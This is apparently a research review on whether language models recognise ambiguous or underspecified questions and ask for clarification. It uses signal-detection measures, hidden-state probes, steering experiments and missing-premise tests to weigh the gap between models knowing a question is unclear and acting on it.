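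A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. With a d′ of 1, a judge with no bias toward either verdict would be right about 69% of the time, and with a d′ of 2 about 84%. GPT-4.1's 0.645 is a modest score, though it is the best of the ten. The criterion comes from the same two numbers:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.690 + 0.045) = −0.37

The negative sign means that GPT-4.1 leans toward saying "ambiguous". GPT-4 has a c of +1.30, so it leans heavily the other way.

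GPT-4.1 called 654 of the 1,000 questions ambiguous, and 434 of those (66%) were labeled ambiguous. Picking questions at random would have given 57.5%, so the model's judgments were better than chance, but not by much.

A bias toward labeling questions ambiguous inflates the gap between recognizing and asking. A model that can't detect ambiguity, but labels 70% of both ambiguous and unambiguous questions ambiguous and never asks for clarification, would show a gap of 70 percentage points. Qwen2.5 14B comes close to this. Its gap is 68 points, but its hit rate exceeds its false alarm rate by only 1.5 points, which is well within chance for a sample of this size. GPT-4 has the smallest gap because it rarely labels questions ambiguous, yet its d′ is higher than that of six models with much larger gaps.

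A cruder calculation shows how much of the gap is left without the guesses. Suppose that GPT-4.1 truly recognizes a share k of the ambiguous questions, and that it calls the rest ambiguous as readily as it does clear questions:

0.755 = k + (1 − k) × 0.518

This gives k ≈ 0.49. GPT-4.1 would then recognize about half of the ambiguous questions but ask a clarifying question for about 0.3% of them, so the gap is still large. For Qwen2.5 14B, k is about 0.05 and the gap nearly disappears. "Knowing but not showing" therefore fairly describes the stronger models in the table, but there is little sign that the weakest three recognized the ambiguity.

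The labels affect these figures too. Using their stricter definition, Lee and colleagues found that about a third of the questions labeled ambiguous are clear. If that is right, and GPT-4.1 calls those questions ambiguous as often as it does other clear ones, its real hit rate is about 87% and its d′ about 1.1. The same correction barely improves Qwen2.5 14B's figures. Labeling errors are less likely to explain the false alarms. Su and Cardie also had the models judge 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each worded to leave only one reading, and GPT-4.1 called 52% of those ambiguous.

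The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence varies equally for ambiguous and clear questions. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal variances, which needs confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Su and Cardie's figures don't include such ratings, so small differences in d′ between their models shouldn't be given much weight.

A model that correctly judges a question ambiguous may not have found the reading that people had in mind. Su and Cardie had GPT-5 sort the models' explanations for their correct "ambiguous" verdicts by type. Almost all the models attributed the ambiguity to a name shared by several people or things more often than people did, and mentioned scope less often. A question about where fighting happened in the First World War, for example, is ambiguous in scope because the answer could be a continent or a single battle. These results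 compare overall shares, so they don't show which individual explanations were wrong.

### Retrieved passages

Many assistants search for documents before they reply, so the runs with Wikipedia passages are closer to how people use assistants. The passages raised average accuracy across the ten models from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. With the passages, the models also asked clarifying questions less often. On ambiguous questions, Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%, and five of the six OpenAI models ended at 0.2% or less.

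Su and Cardie think models mainly take the passages as a sign that a question has an answer, so they call it clear without checking for other readings. The hit rates partly support this. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous without passages and 62% with them. But its false alarm rate fell even more, from 62% to 36%. Applying the formula for d′ to the runs with passages gives higher sensitivity for nine of the ten models. GPT-4o's rose from 0.55 to 0.68 and Haiku's from 0.19 to 0.63. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which called 79% of the clear questions ambiguous when given passages.

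The passages therefore seem to have made most models less inclined to say "ambiguous" while helping them tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Haiku's behavior changed in a similar way, as it asked less often but more selectively. Its rate of asking about clear questions fell from 5.4% to 0.5%, much further than its rate on ambiguous ones. With passages, however, seven of the ten models judged more of the rewritten questions ambiguous. Passages about several versions of a film may make even a precise question about one version look unclear.

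### What each prompt invites

The judging prompt lists signs of an ambiguous question, one of which is that it could refer to different entities, time periods or contexts. With some effort, a reader can find such a possibility in nearly any question about a film, a sports record or a public office. The required format also puts the verdict first and the possible interpretations last, so a model that doesn't reason before replying has to give its verdict before it has written down any interpretations.

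The answering prompt, by contrast, appears to discourage asking. Su and Cardie print their judging prompt but not their answering prompt, which they describe as asking the model to answer the question directly. They scored the replies against reference answers. If the prompt did ask for a direct answer, a model that replied with a question would have failed to follow it. Models might ask more often in a chat where a user types a bare question, with no such instruction.

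Lee and colleagues show that the wording of a prompt can greatly change a single model's score. They tested Qwen2.5 14B on factual questions and measured its F1 on the ambiguous ones. The model scored 3.7 with a simple question-answering prompt and 45.3 with a prompt that raised the possibility of ambiguity. The higher score doesn't establish that the second prompt brought out hidden knowledge, because a detector that calls every question ambiguous scores 49.7 on the same test. Llama 2 7B got exactly that score with the second prompt, and scored zero on the clear questions.

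Prompts seem to affect the criterion in other judgment tasks too. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments with prompts meant to bias models toward one verdict, for example by stating how common each answer is. These prompts mostly shifted the criterion and left sensitivity about the same, and the size of the shift depended on the wording. The paper concludes that a criterion is a property of the model and prompt together. If so, the rate at which GPT-4.1 calls questions ambiguous is defined only for a particular prompt.

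Models can also be biased toward one answer word regardless of the question. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed some questions to ask whether it was a mistake. For four of the 16 models tested this way, an apparent reluctance to act was almost entirely a bias toward the word "No". Su and Cardie's prompt always asks for "AMBIGUOUS" or "UNAMBIGUOUS", in that order. Asking instead whether each question is clear, and reversing the order of the answer options, would show how much of the models' false alarm rate comes from the wording.

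### Newer models

None of the ten models Su and Cardie tested is current in late 2026. (They list Claude 3.5 models in their main results, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 instead in one appendix table of accuracies.) Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison on the newest models, though several groups have measured one half of it.

In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly asked three small open models whether AmbigQA questions were ambiguous, attaching a Wikipedia passage to each. The models' probability of "yes" identified ambiguous questions hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen3 4B, 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-4.1's d′ of 0.645 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68, assuming that scores for ambiguous and unambiguous questions are normally distributed with equal variance. The weak results for small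 models in Su and Cardie's table are therefore not specific to their prompt.

Larger models can do well on a related task. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 business scenarios and put three of four types of ambiguity into each. One type is a vague goal, such as "broad market adoption". They gave the models definitions and examples of the types and told them to name exactly three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were 96% correct, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 92%, GPT-5.1's 88% and DeepSeek 3.2's 83%.

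These scores are less impressive than they look, because random choices would be 75% correct. The task amounts to finding the one type that is absent, which Gemini did in 26 of the 30 scenarios, GPT-5.1 in 19 and DeepSeek in 15. Guessing would find it in seven or eight. So these models can match a description of an ambiguity to an instance of it, some of them very well. But every scenario was ambiguous and the models had that information, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate and can't be compared with Su and Cardie's.

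Some newer models ask much more than 5% of the time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models as agents on office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never did. Giving a model this tool hints that someone is there to reply.

How often a model asks for clarification may depend even more on the software around it than on the model itself. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 tasks from which they had removed or blurred information. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that assemble an agent's context and carry out its actions. The rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. A low rate in one harness is therefore poor evidence that a model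 has a fixed tendency not to ask. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the models would have called the tasks ambiguous.

### Judging and asking about the same question

The gap is a claim about individual questions: a model recognizes that this one is ambiguous, and answers it anyway. Measuring it takes both results for every question. The figure needed is the share of the questions a model judges ambiguous that it also asks about:

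P(asks | judges ambiguous) = (questions it judges ambiguous and asks about) / (questions it judges ambiguous)

Su and Cardie report how often models judged ambiguous questions to be ambiguous and how often they asked for clarification, but not how often they did both for the same question. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged about 395 of the 575 ambiguous questions ambiguous and asked for clarification on about 28. If all 28 were among the 395, it asked about 7% of the questions it had recognized and none of the others. If the 28 were spread evenly, it asked about 5% of both groups, and its judgment made no difference to whether it asked. All 28 could also be among the 180 questions it had judged clear. The published averages fit all three possibilities, but only the first would suggest that recognition leads to asking.

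The averages do limit how often a model could have asked a clarifying question under one prompt about a question it judged ambiguous under the other. The limit is 7% for Haiku and 0.5% (two of 434 questions) for GPT-4.1, so both certainly did this very rarely. The averages are much less informative for models that ask more often. A model that judges 70 of 100 questions ambiguous and asks about 50 could be asking about anywhere from 29% to 71% of the ones it judged ambiguous.

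The share should also be compared with how often the model asks about questions it judges clear. If the two rates are the same, the model isn't acting on its judgment, however often it asks. Models can also ask when they don't need to. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask when an answer would be valuable, reports that methods with similar rates of asking about vague instructions can differ substantially in how accurately they decide when to ask. Each question should also go through both prompts several times, because a model may reverse a borderline verdict on a second try.

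*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) comes closer to this measure. It compares how often reasoning models detect that a problem lacks information with how often they decline to give a final answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised both rates, but a clear gap remained. However, the paper measures abstention in general rather than asking specifically.

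*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) more directly links a model's uncertainty to whether it asks questions. In its experiments, models receive instructions to place pieces, and an instruction may fit more than one piece. The researchers elicited each model's beliefs about which piece was meant and measured how widely those beliefs were spread. All three models asked more often when their beliefs were more spread out, but the effect was too weak for uncertainty to trigger a question reliably.

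## Whether ambiguity is represented inside the model

When researchers ask small open models whether a question is ambiguous, the answers are hardly better than guesses. But a simple classifier applied to the hidden states of such models can separate ambiguous questions from clear ones with more than 90% accuracy. If the classifier detects ambiguity itself rather than something correlated with it, these models contain information about ambiguity that doesn't appear in their default behavior or their stated judgments. This would be stronger evidence that models know a question is ambiguous but don't ask about it if they also use that information when they write a reply.

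### What a probe can show

The probe that Zhang and colleagues use turns the average of a question's hidden states at one layer into a probability *p* that the question is ambiguous. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant, and leaves the language model alone. It uses labeled questions, with y = 1 for an ambiguous question and y = 0 for a clear one, and tries to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

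loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Training penalizes the probe heavily for a confident wrong answer and hardly at all for a confident right one. Because the probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, it succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two kinds of question in the space of hidden states.

Decoding ambiguity with a probe does not show that the model uses that information or could report it if asked. A probe could probably also detect whether a question begins with a capital letter, but that would not show that the capital affects the answer. The probe also has an advantage over the model because it is trained on hundreds of labeled examples of the same distinction that the test measures.

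### Ambiguity-encoding neurons

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the layer 14 hidden states of three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, then tested it on 1,000 new questions of each kind. They also had the models judge the questions themselves, with prompts from CLAM and CLAMBER. The last column shows the score from the best of three such prompts. Guessing would score 50%.

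| Model and dataset | Probe on all dimensions | Probe on one to three dimensions | Best prompted judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AmbigQA | 93.3% | 90.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AmbigQA | 90.7% | 88.6% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B, AmbigQA | 95.3% | 92.0% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B, SituatedQA | 94.1% | 92.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SituatedQA | 95.4% | 94.0% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 7B, SituatedQA | 97.1% | 96.9% | 50.4% |

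The hidden states clearly contain information that separates the two sets of questions, but the models could barely report it. GPT-4.1's own verdict was the evidence that it recognized ambiguity, whereas these models neither ask for clarification nor call the question ambiguous when prompted. It would therefore be a stretch to say that they recognize the ambiguity but don't report it.

More surprisingly, the probe's accuracy depends mostly on very few dimensions of the hidden state (middle column). Zhang and colleagues ranked the dimensions by the size of their weights in the probe, added random noise to the top few and measured how far accuracy fell. Disturbing a single dimension caused most of the drop in accuracy for Mistral (number 2070) and Gemma (number 1995). For Llama it took three (788, 1384 and 4062). The researchers call these "ambiguity-encoding neurons", though each is one position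 in the hidden state and not a neuron in the usual sense. The same positions ranked highest for both datasets, and a probe trained on one dataset worked well on the other.

The signal also appears very early. Accuracy levels off before layer 5 in all three models, and Gemma's single dimension already gives more than 90% at layer 2. This is odd if the probe detects the kind of ambiguity found in AmbigQA. The question about Clay Matthews's sacks is ambiguous only because two players share the name, and a model would presumably need more than a couple of layers to retrieve that fact. Perhaps the early layers pick up something more general, such as a lack of specific detail. Or the probe may respond to a difference between the two sets of questions that has little to do with ambiguity.

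### Steering toward abstention

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these dimensions affect what the models write by steering the models. They took 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and 100 clear ones that it had answered, and appended a phrase to each input to reinforce the intended style of reply. They used the first principal component of the averaged hidden states, the direction along which the 200 examples vary most, as the steering vector. They then steered the model on 500 ambiguous questions that it had answered directly, so the abstention rate started at 0%.

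Llama abstained on 52.0% of the AmbigQA questions when only its three key dimensions were changed, and on 62.8% when the whole vector was applied. Changing one dimension led Mistral to abstain on 18.0% and Gemma on 13.2%, compared with 68.8% and 53.6% for the whole vector. On ambiguous questions where the models had abstained, changing the key dimensions in the opposite direction produced direct answers in 17% to 56% of cases, whereas changing them in the original direction left at least 92% of the abstentions in place. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change and isn't just the result of disturbing the model.

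The vector could represent a general reluctance to answer rather than ambiguity, because it was derived by comparing ambiguous questions that the model declined to answer with clear questions that it answered. Steering the model with this vector on clear questions would distinguish the two. The model should start declining those questions if the vector represents reluctance, but one might expect it to keep answering them if the vector represents ambiguity.

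Zhang and colleagues did not test steering on clear questions. They reasoned that a real system would steer the model only after a classifier had labeled a question ambiguous, so they tested the classifier instead, on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of mostly clear trivia questions. It correctly classified 89% to 98% of them as clear, depending on the model and the training set. This result is useful for an application, but it leaves open whether steering would make the models abstain on every question, including clear ones.

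Abstention here also covers much more than asking. The judge, GPT-4.1, counted any reply as abstention if it pointed out that the question was vague or declined to answer for lack of information. Two of the published examples don't ask the user anything. Llama, after steering, said that it couldn't search for a specific YouTube video but could describe some of the most viewed ones. Mistral, asked who has won the most men's world cups, replied that the answer depends on the context.

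### Question length as a rival explanation

Most of the clear questions in these experiments are rewrites, which tend to be longer than the originals, so a probe that measured length would look at least somewhat like an ambiguity detector. There is a specific reason to suspect that Mistral's dimension 2070 measures length.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few of the numbers in a model's hidden states are very large, often thousands of times the median. These massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and on a few tokens, typically the first token or a punctuation mark, and they barely change from one text to the next. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on five standard tests stayed at 69% when the researchers replaced these activations with their average values, but dropped to 37% when they set them to zero, so the model evidently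 relies on them as constants.

In Mistral 7B, the massive activations are in dimension 2070. Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the match with Zhang and colleagues' result is unlikely to be a coincidence. The two groups used different versions of the model, but Sun and colleagues found that massive activations mostly keep their values and positions after instruction tuning. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, also found massive activations in the base model of the version that Zhang and colleagues probed.

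Averaging turns such a constant into a measure of length. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, show that when a text begins with the special start token that models usually receive, Mistral's huge value moves to that token and disappears from the first punctuation mark. If one token out of T has the value M, the average in that dimension is

M/T + r

where r is the small contribution of all the other tokens. For a rough idea of M, Sun and colleagues measured a value of 7,100 in Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral, and Oh and colleagues put Mixtral's values at about ten times Mistral's. So take M = 700:

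Question of 10 tokens: 700 / 10 = 70

Question of 14 tokens: 700 / 14 = 50

Typical values in a hidden state are below 1, so r has little effect compared with a difference of 20. A probe with its threshold at 60 would classify every question of up to 11 tokens as ambiguous and every longer one as clear, whatever the questions were about.

If the huge value is on the start token, it can't contain any information about the question. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that each token in models of this kind can draw only on the tokens before it. Nothing comes before the start token, so its hidden state is the same for every question. Only T and r can vary in the average.

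In Mistral 7B, massive activations appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant through the middle layers, including layer 14. An average that depends on them would start to track length at about the depth where the probes' accuracy rises sharply, which also fits the explanation that the probes are detecting length.

The steering vector may have the same problem. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large activations, one or two components can account for 50% to 90% of the variation at the affected layers. If length drives the largest variation in the averaged states, the vector will point largely along the massive dimension. Steering along a dimension that the model relies on so heavily could easily change its replies, even if the dimension is unrelated to ambiguity.

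Length may explain only part of this result. For length alone to produce 90% accuracy, the average lengths of the two sets of questions would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart, assuming both sets follow bell curves of equal width. With a standard deviation of three tokens, for example, the rewrites would need to be about eight tokens longer on average, but Zhang and colleagues' example rewrite adds only two words. Formatting could also contribute. Without a start token, Mistral's huge value is on the first punctuation mark, so the average would also depend on how the questions are punctuated.

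It is also uncertain whether the explanation extends to the other two models, because the link between the key dimension and massive activations has been established only for Mistral. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama 3 8B, and Owen and colleagues found them in Gemma 7B, though only when the text began with a start token. But *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that the largest values in Llama 3 8B are only 30 to 40, perhaps because of which tokens it measured. Anyone with the open weights could check the other two models by running a start token through each and seeing whether the largest values are in dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062 for Llama and 1995 for Gemma.

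The length explanation is inferred from two papers, neither of which tests it. Zhang and colleagues' other checks don't rule it out. The clear questions are longer in both AmbigQA and SituatedQA, so a length detector would transfer between them. Trivia questions often include a lot of detail, so it would also classify most of TriviaQA as clear. Researchers could settle the matter with a length-matched test, either by pairing each ambiguous question with a clear one that has the same number of tokens or by padding the ambiguous questions with empty phrases such as "Could you please tell me". If the single-dimension probe's accuracy then fell to about 50%, it had been measuring length. Leaving the start token out of the average would be an even simpler check.

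### Missing information in mathematics and in documents

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) used a probe that reads only the last token of the prompt, which avoids the averaging problem. They used it to look for a related property rather than ambiguity itself, namely whether a question can be answered from the information given. According to them, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues had already shown in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) that probes can detect questions whose accompanying text lacks the answer, and that such probes carry over from one reading-comprehension dataset to another.

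Kamiński and colleagues tested six open models from four families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, on six datasets:

| What is missing | Datasets |
|---|---|
| A fact in the question | SUM and UMWP, the two sets of altered mathematics problems |
| The answer in an accompanying text | SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue |
| Any agreed or known answer | SelfAware and KUQ, with questions such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" |

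Within a single dataset, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. They also worked across datasets with the same kind of gap. Probes trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on the other scored 0.77 to 0.97 across the six models, and the same test on the reading-comprehension datasets gave 0.77 to 0.90.

The researchers compared each probe with a classifier that uses only which words a question contains, giving more weight to rare ones. The probes beat it by at least 0.44 on the mathematics and reading-comprehension sets. SUM is an especially good test because it pairs each altered problem with a nearly identical original, which gives a word-based classifier almost no useful information. The models' hidden states seem to encode that a number is missing from a mathematics problem.

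Probes transferred inconsistently between different kinds of gap. Between mathematics and SQuAD, the AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and the direction of the test. The researchers consider it unresolved whether models represent "nobody knows" separately from "you haven't told me". Probes trained on SelfAware were close to guessing on SUM, at 0.46 to 0.57, which could mean that the representations are separate. But SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in source and topic, so a word-based classifier alone scores 0.94 on it. After the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that the words could predict, the transfer to SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models.

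None of the six datasets consists of ambiguous requests. SUM and UMWP come closest, but most of their altered problems are underspecified or otherwise flawed rather than open to more than one reading. Kamiński and colleagues provide good evidence that models represent that a fact is missing, at least in mathematics, but they don't show that a model represents the two readings of "What is the capital of Georgia?" They also ran no steering experiments, so they don't show whether the models use the information that the probes decode.

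### From single questions to conversations

A probe would be most useful in a conversation, where it could signal that the user hasn't yet said enough. To test this, Kamiński and colleagues created 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one fact at a time. In one, the task is to work out how much money a muffin sale raises if the user bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, sets aside a quarter of them to donate and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers labeled each turn as underspecified until the user had given every necessary fact.

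The probes trained on single questions failed on conversations. In three of the four models tested, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers, where they had worked best before. Scores far below 0.5 mean the probes often ranked the turns in the wrong order. In 74% to 98% of the conversations, they indicated that the user had said enough while a necessary fact was still missing, typically one or two turns too soon.

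New probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but most of that reflects how far the conversation has progressed, since later turns are more often answerable. A rule based only on relative position also scores 0.93. Among turns with the same number, the probes averaged about 0.80, and a word-based classifier that saw only the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states do contain information about whether a turn is answerable, but a very simple program can also extract it from the text, so these results give no reason to think the models understand what is missing.

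### Letting a probe decide when to ask

Even a crude signal might help if it prompted a question at the right moment. Kamiński and colleagues used a probe to estimate the probability that each turn was underspecified. When the estimate was at least 0.5, a program instructed the model to ask one clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with one fact not yet revealed. The researchers checked 60 of these exchanges by hand and judged 56 correct.

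They compared this arrangement with several others. In the "recap" condition, just before the model gives its final answer, the program restates everything the user has said. The table shows how often each model got the task right at the end.

| Condition | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Instruction to ask when unsure | 76% | 81% | 46% | 77% |
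| Recap | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |
| Questions when the probe fires | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
| Questions when the true label says "underspecified" | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| Questions at random, equally often | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |

Between 74% and 88% of the turns on which the probe fired were underspecified, compared with 55% to 58% for random timing, and success was 14 to 28 percentage points higher than with random questions. Compared with ordinary generation, the probe helped Granite and Gemma, made no clear difference to Ministral and made Qwen worse. The recap did better than the probe for every model, although the difference for Ministral was tiny.

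Better detection would have changed little, because even perfect labels added at most eight points to the probe's results. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is using the clarification they get. In all four models, success was higher than with perfect labels when the program kept prompting for questions until the user had no facts left to reveal. This gives their conclusion some support, though the comparison depends on knowing the script.

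The design also lets a model recover from not asking, because the simulated user eventually reveals every remaining fact either way. In the muffin conversation, the probe missed the third turn, and Qwen answered $144 because it didn't yet know about the donation. The user then mentioned the donation unprompted, and Qwen corrected its answer to $108. Overall, conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one. A real user might well have accepted $144. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of asking when the user won't volunteer what is missing.

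In ordinary generation, the models answered prematurely in 92% to 99% of the conversations. With the probe, this fell to between 23% and 69%. The hidden states contained enough information to time many of the questions, but the models didn't act on it by default.

On single questions, where the probe triggered a fixed refusal rather than a clarifying question, it raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 points over ordinary generation. Adding one line to the prompt that told the model to abstain if it couldn't answer beat the probe by 5 to 9 points. Much of the probe's trouble came from its threshold. For Qwen and Granite, a probe trained on other datasets fired on at least 94% of the mathematics problems, answerable or not, and never fired on SQuAD. A probe that ranks questions well within a dataset can still be useless there if its threshold hasn't been adjusted.

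### Steering models that answer questions about images

*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to turn such a signal into clarifying questions. It deals with vision-language models, which take both images and text. When asked an ambiguous question, such as "What is the man holding?" about a picture of several men, these models tend to pick one man and answer. *AMBISTEER* tried to change this in three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The goal was for the models to ask which person or thing the user meant on the ClearVQA dataset, and to answer for each candidate on the AQuA dataset.

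The steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states produced by paired replies to the same image and question. One reply in each pair deals with the ambiguity, and the other commits to a single reading. Because the input is the same within each pair, the vector represents a way of replying rather than the ambiguity of the input.

On 300 ambiguous ClearVQA questions, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification at these rates:

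| Condition | Rate of clarification |
|---|---|
| Steering only | 0.03 |
| Instruction to ask if the question is unclear | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.92 |

Steering alone also did little for the other two models, with rates below 0.20 on ClearVQA. The vector seems to strengthen a behavior that the instruction has already made available, but to have little effect without the instruction.

The rate of 0.92 is little evidence that the model recognizes ambiguity. On a balanced test that also includes 300 clear questions, Qwen3-VL replied appropriately 63.0% of the time with the instruction alone and 51.3% with steering added. Together with the rates above, these figures imply that the model asked about roughly 18% of the clear questions with the instruction alone, and properly answered fewer than a quarter of them with steering added. Steering made the model much more willing to ask (a shift in criterion,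 in signal detection terms), but no better, and probably worse, at telling when a question was needed.

Riedler and colleagues then added a probe that uses Qwen3-VL's hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the input is ambiguous. Its accuracy was 77.2% on ClearVQA and 93.8% on AQuA. The program adds the steering vector if the probe predicts ambiguity and subtracts it otherwise. Averaged over the models and datasets, the instruction and steering without the probe had produced the behavior intended for ambiguous inputs on 86.4% of ambiguous inputs and 66.3% of clear ones. Adding the probe lowered these rates to 73.6% and 17.0%, and the share of inputs that the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%.

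This is some of the better evidence that a model can hold information about ambiguity without using it. Qwen3-VL's hidden states contained information about which questions were ambiguous, and its replies improved when a program used that information to steer it. On ClearVQA its score rose from 63.0% with the instruction to 73.8% with the probe and steering. But the model didn't use the information this way on its own; people had to supply labeled examples, an instruction and a vector. The information may also partly reflect wording, since ClearVQA's makers created its ambiguous questions by removing detail from clear ones. The probe trained on Qwen3-VL also controlled the steering of the other two models, so their improvement isn't evidence of what their own hidden states contain.

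Prompting a model to respond to ambiguity didn't ensure a good response. A human annotator checked 100 AQuA replies from each model, 50 of them to ambiguous inputs. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 of those 50 described several candidates correctly, and another 9 to 16 covered several but got facts about the image wrong.

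## Whether models notice missing information without being prompted

Asking a model "Is this request ambiguous?" hints at a problem it is supposed to notice on its own, and users don't normally ask this. A stricter test is to give the model an incomplete request without comment and check whether its reply, or the reasoning it writes first, mentions the missing information.

Telling models to check for missing information can make them notice it more often. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* used incomplete questions from mathematics, history, science and medicine. Without prompting, a version of Qwen3 named the missing or unclear information in its reasoning 52.9% of the time, and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so 45.3% of the time. When the prompt told them to check first that they had all the necessary information,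 these rates rose to 72.8% and 56.5%. A test that included this instruction would therefore overstate Qwen3's unprompted rate by about 20 percentage points. The instruction had an even larger effect on abstention, which rose from 21.1% to 65.8% for Qwen3 and from 18.6% to 52.7% for the other model.

A model's written reasoning can mislead readers about whether it noticed missing information. The reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer, and a remark like "maybe the problem is incomplete" may be a passing doubt that the model also expresses about complete questions.

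### Word problems with a number removed

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest unprompted test in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They removed one number from each of 582 grade-school word problems, checked by hand that the problems could no longer be solved, and gave them to models with no other instructions. In one problem, Kyle pays $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the model has to find the original price. GPT-4o replied that this depended on the discount and invited the user to supply it. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote in its reasoning that the problem gave no discount and might be incomplete, but it then considered whether 25% was a standard discount and eventually gave an answer based on an assumption.

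To see how common this was, Fan and colleagues split the reasoning of four models into paragraphs and had GPT-4o judge whether each paragraph expressed a suspicion that the answer depended on something unspecified. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Responses with doubt in the reasoning | Average paragraph where doubt first appeared | Final answers that abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 16.5% |
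| Qwen2.5 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 83.3% | 3.9 | 24.6% |
| s1.1 32B | 100% | 1.6 | 16.0% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the models can tell that these problems are unsolvable but don't "dare" to abstain. But the first column may exaggerate how often the models noticed, because the paper doesn't give the same figure for complete problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 54 paragraphs per incomplete problem, and a response counted as noticing if the judge flagged even one paragraph as doubtful. A judge that flagged half of all paragraphs at random would find doubt in practically every response, starting at the second paragraph on average, which is close to what the table shows. Fan and colleagues also found the judge unstable, so they ran it three times.

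Removing a number did change the models' reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on each incomplete problem and 1,226 on each complete one. It used words like "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per incomplete problem and about four times per complete one. A model could write more just because it keeps failing to reach an answer, but together with the examples, these figures suggest that the models often noticed that something was missing.

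In the last column, some of the replies that didn't abstain may still have told the user about the gap. The judge looked only at the final two paragraphs of each response, and it could count a reply as an answer even if the reply stated an assumption before giving a number.

Some models without long reasoning abstained more often. GPT-4o abstained on 46.9% of the incomplete problems and Gemini 1.5 on 54.5%, but each abstained on only 0.5% of the complete ones. So a model can notice a gap and mention it without a hint, at least when the gap is a missing number. Long reasoning doesn't always prevent this, since OpenAI's o1 abstained on 55.7%. But the tendency to keep reasoning instead of abstaining seems easy to pass on through training. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it wrote longer responses and abstained less.

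### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Liu and colleagues claim that reasoning models "err knowingly" when they answer unanswerable problems. In the prompt, they invited "I don't know" as a reply and ruled out extra assumptions, so their test was not fully unprompted. Even so, the five open models correctly abstained on only 16.9% to 54.2% of the 284 unanswerable problems in the SUM test set.

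On the remaining problems, all five models more often reached the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion than made up an answer. They made up answers to between 17% and 28% of the SUM problems. On 300 UMWP problems, most of them easier, the models ran out of tokens less often but made up answers to between 17% and 53%.

To find out what the models had recognized while reasoning, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at the word "wait" or at a paragraph break and made the model give its final answer immediately. In more than half of the runs that never finished, at least one interruption produced a correct "I don't know". The same was true of a smaller share of the runs that ended in a made-up answer. The researchers also asked the models at each stopping point why the question was unanswerable, and the models explained this correctly for a high percentage of questions.

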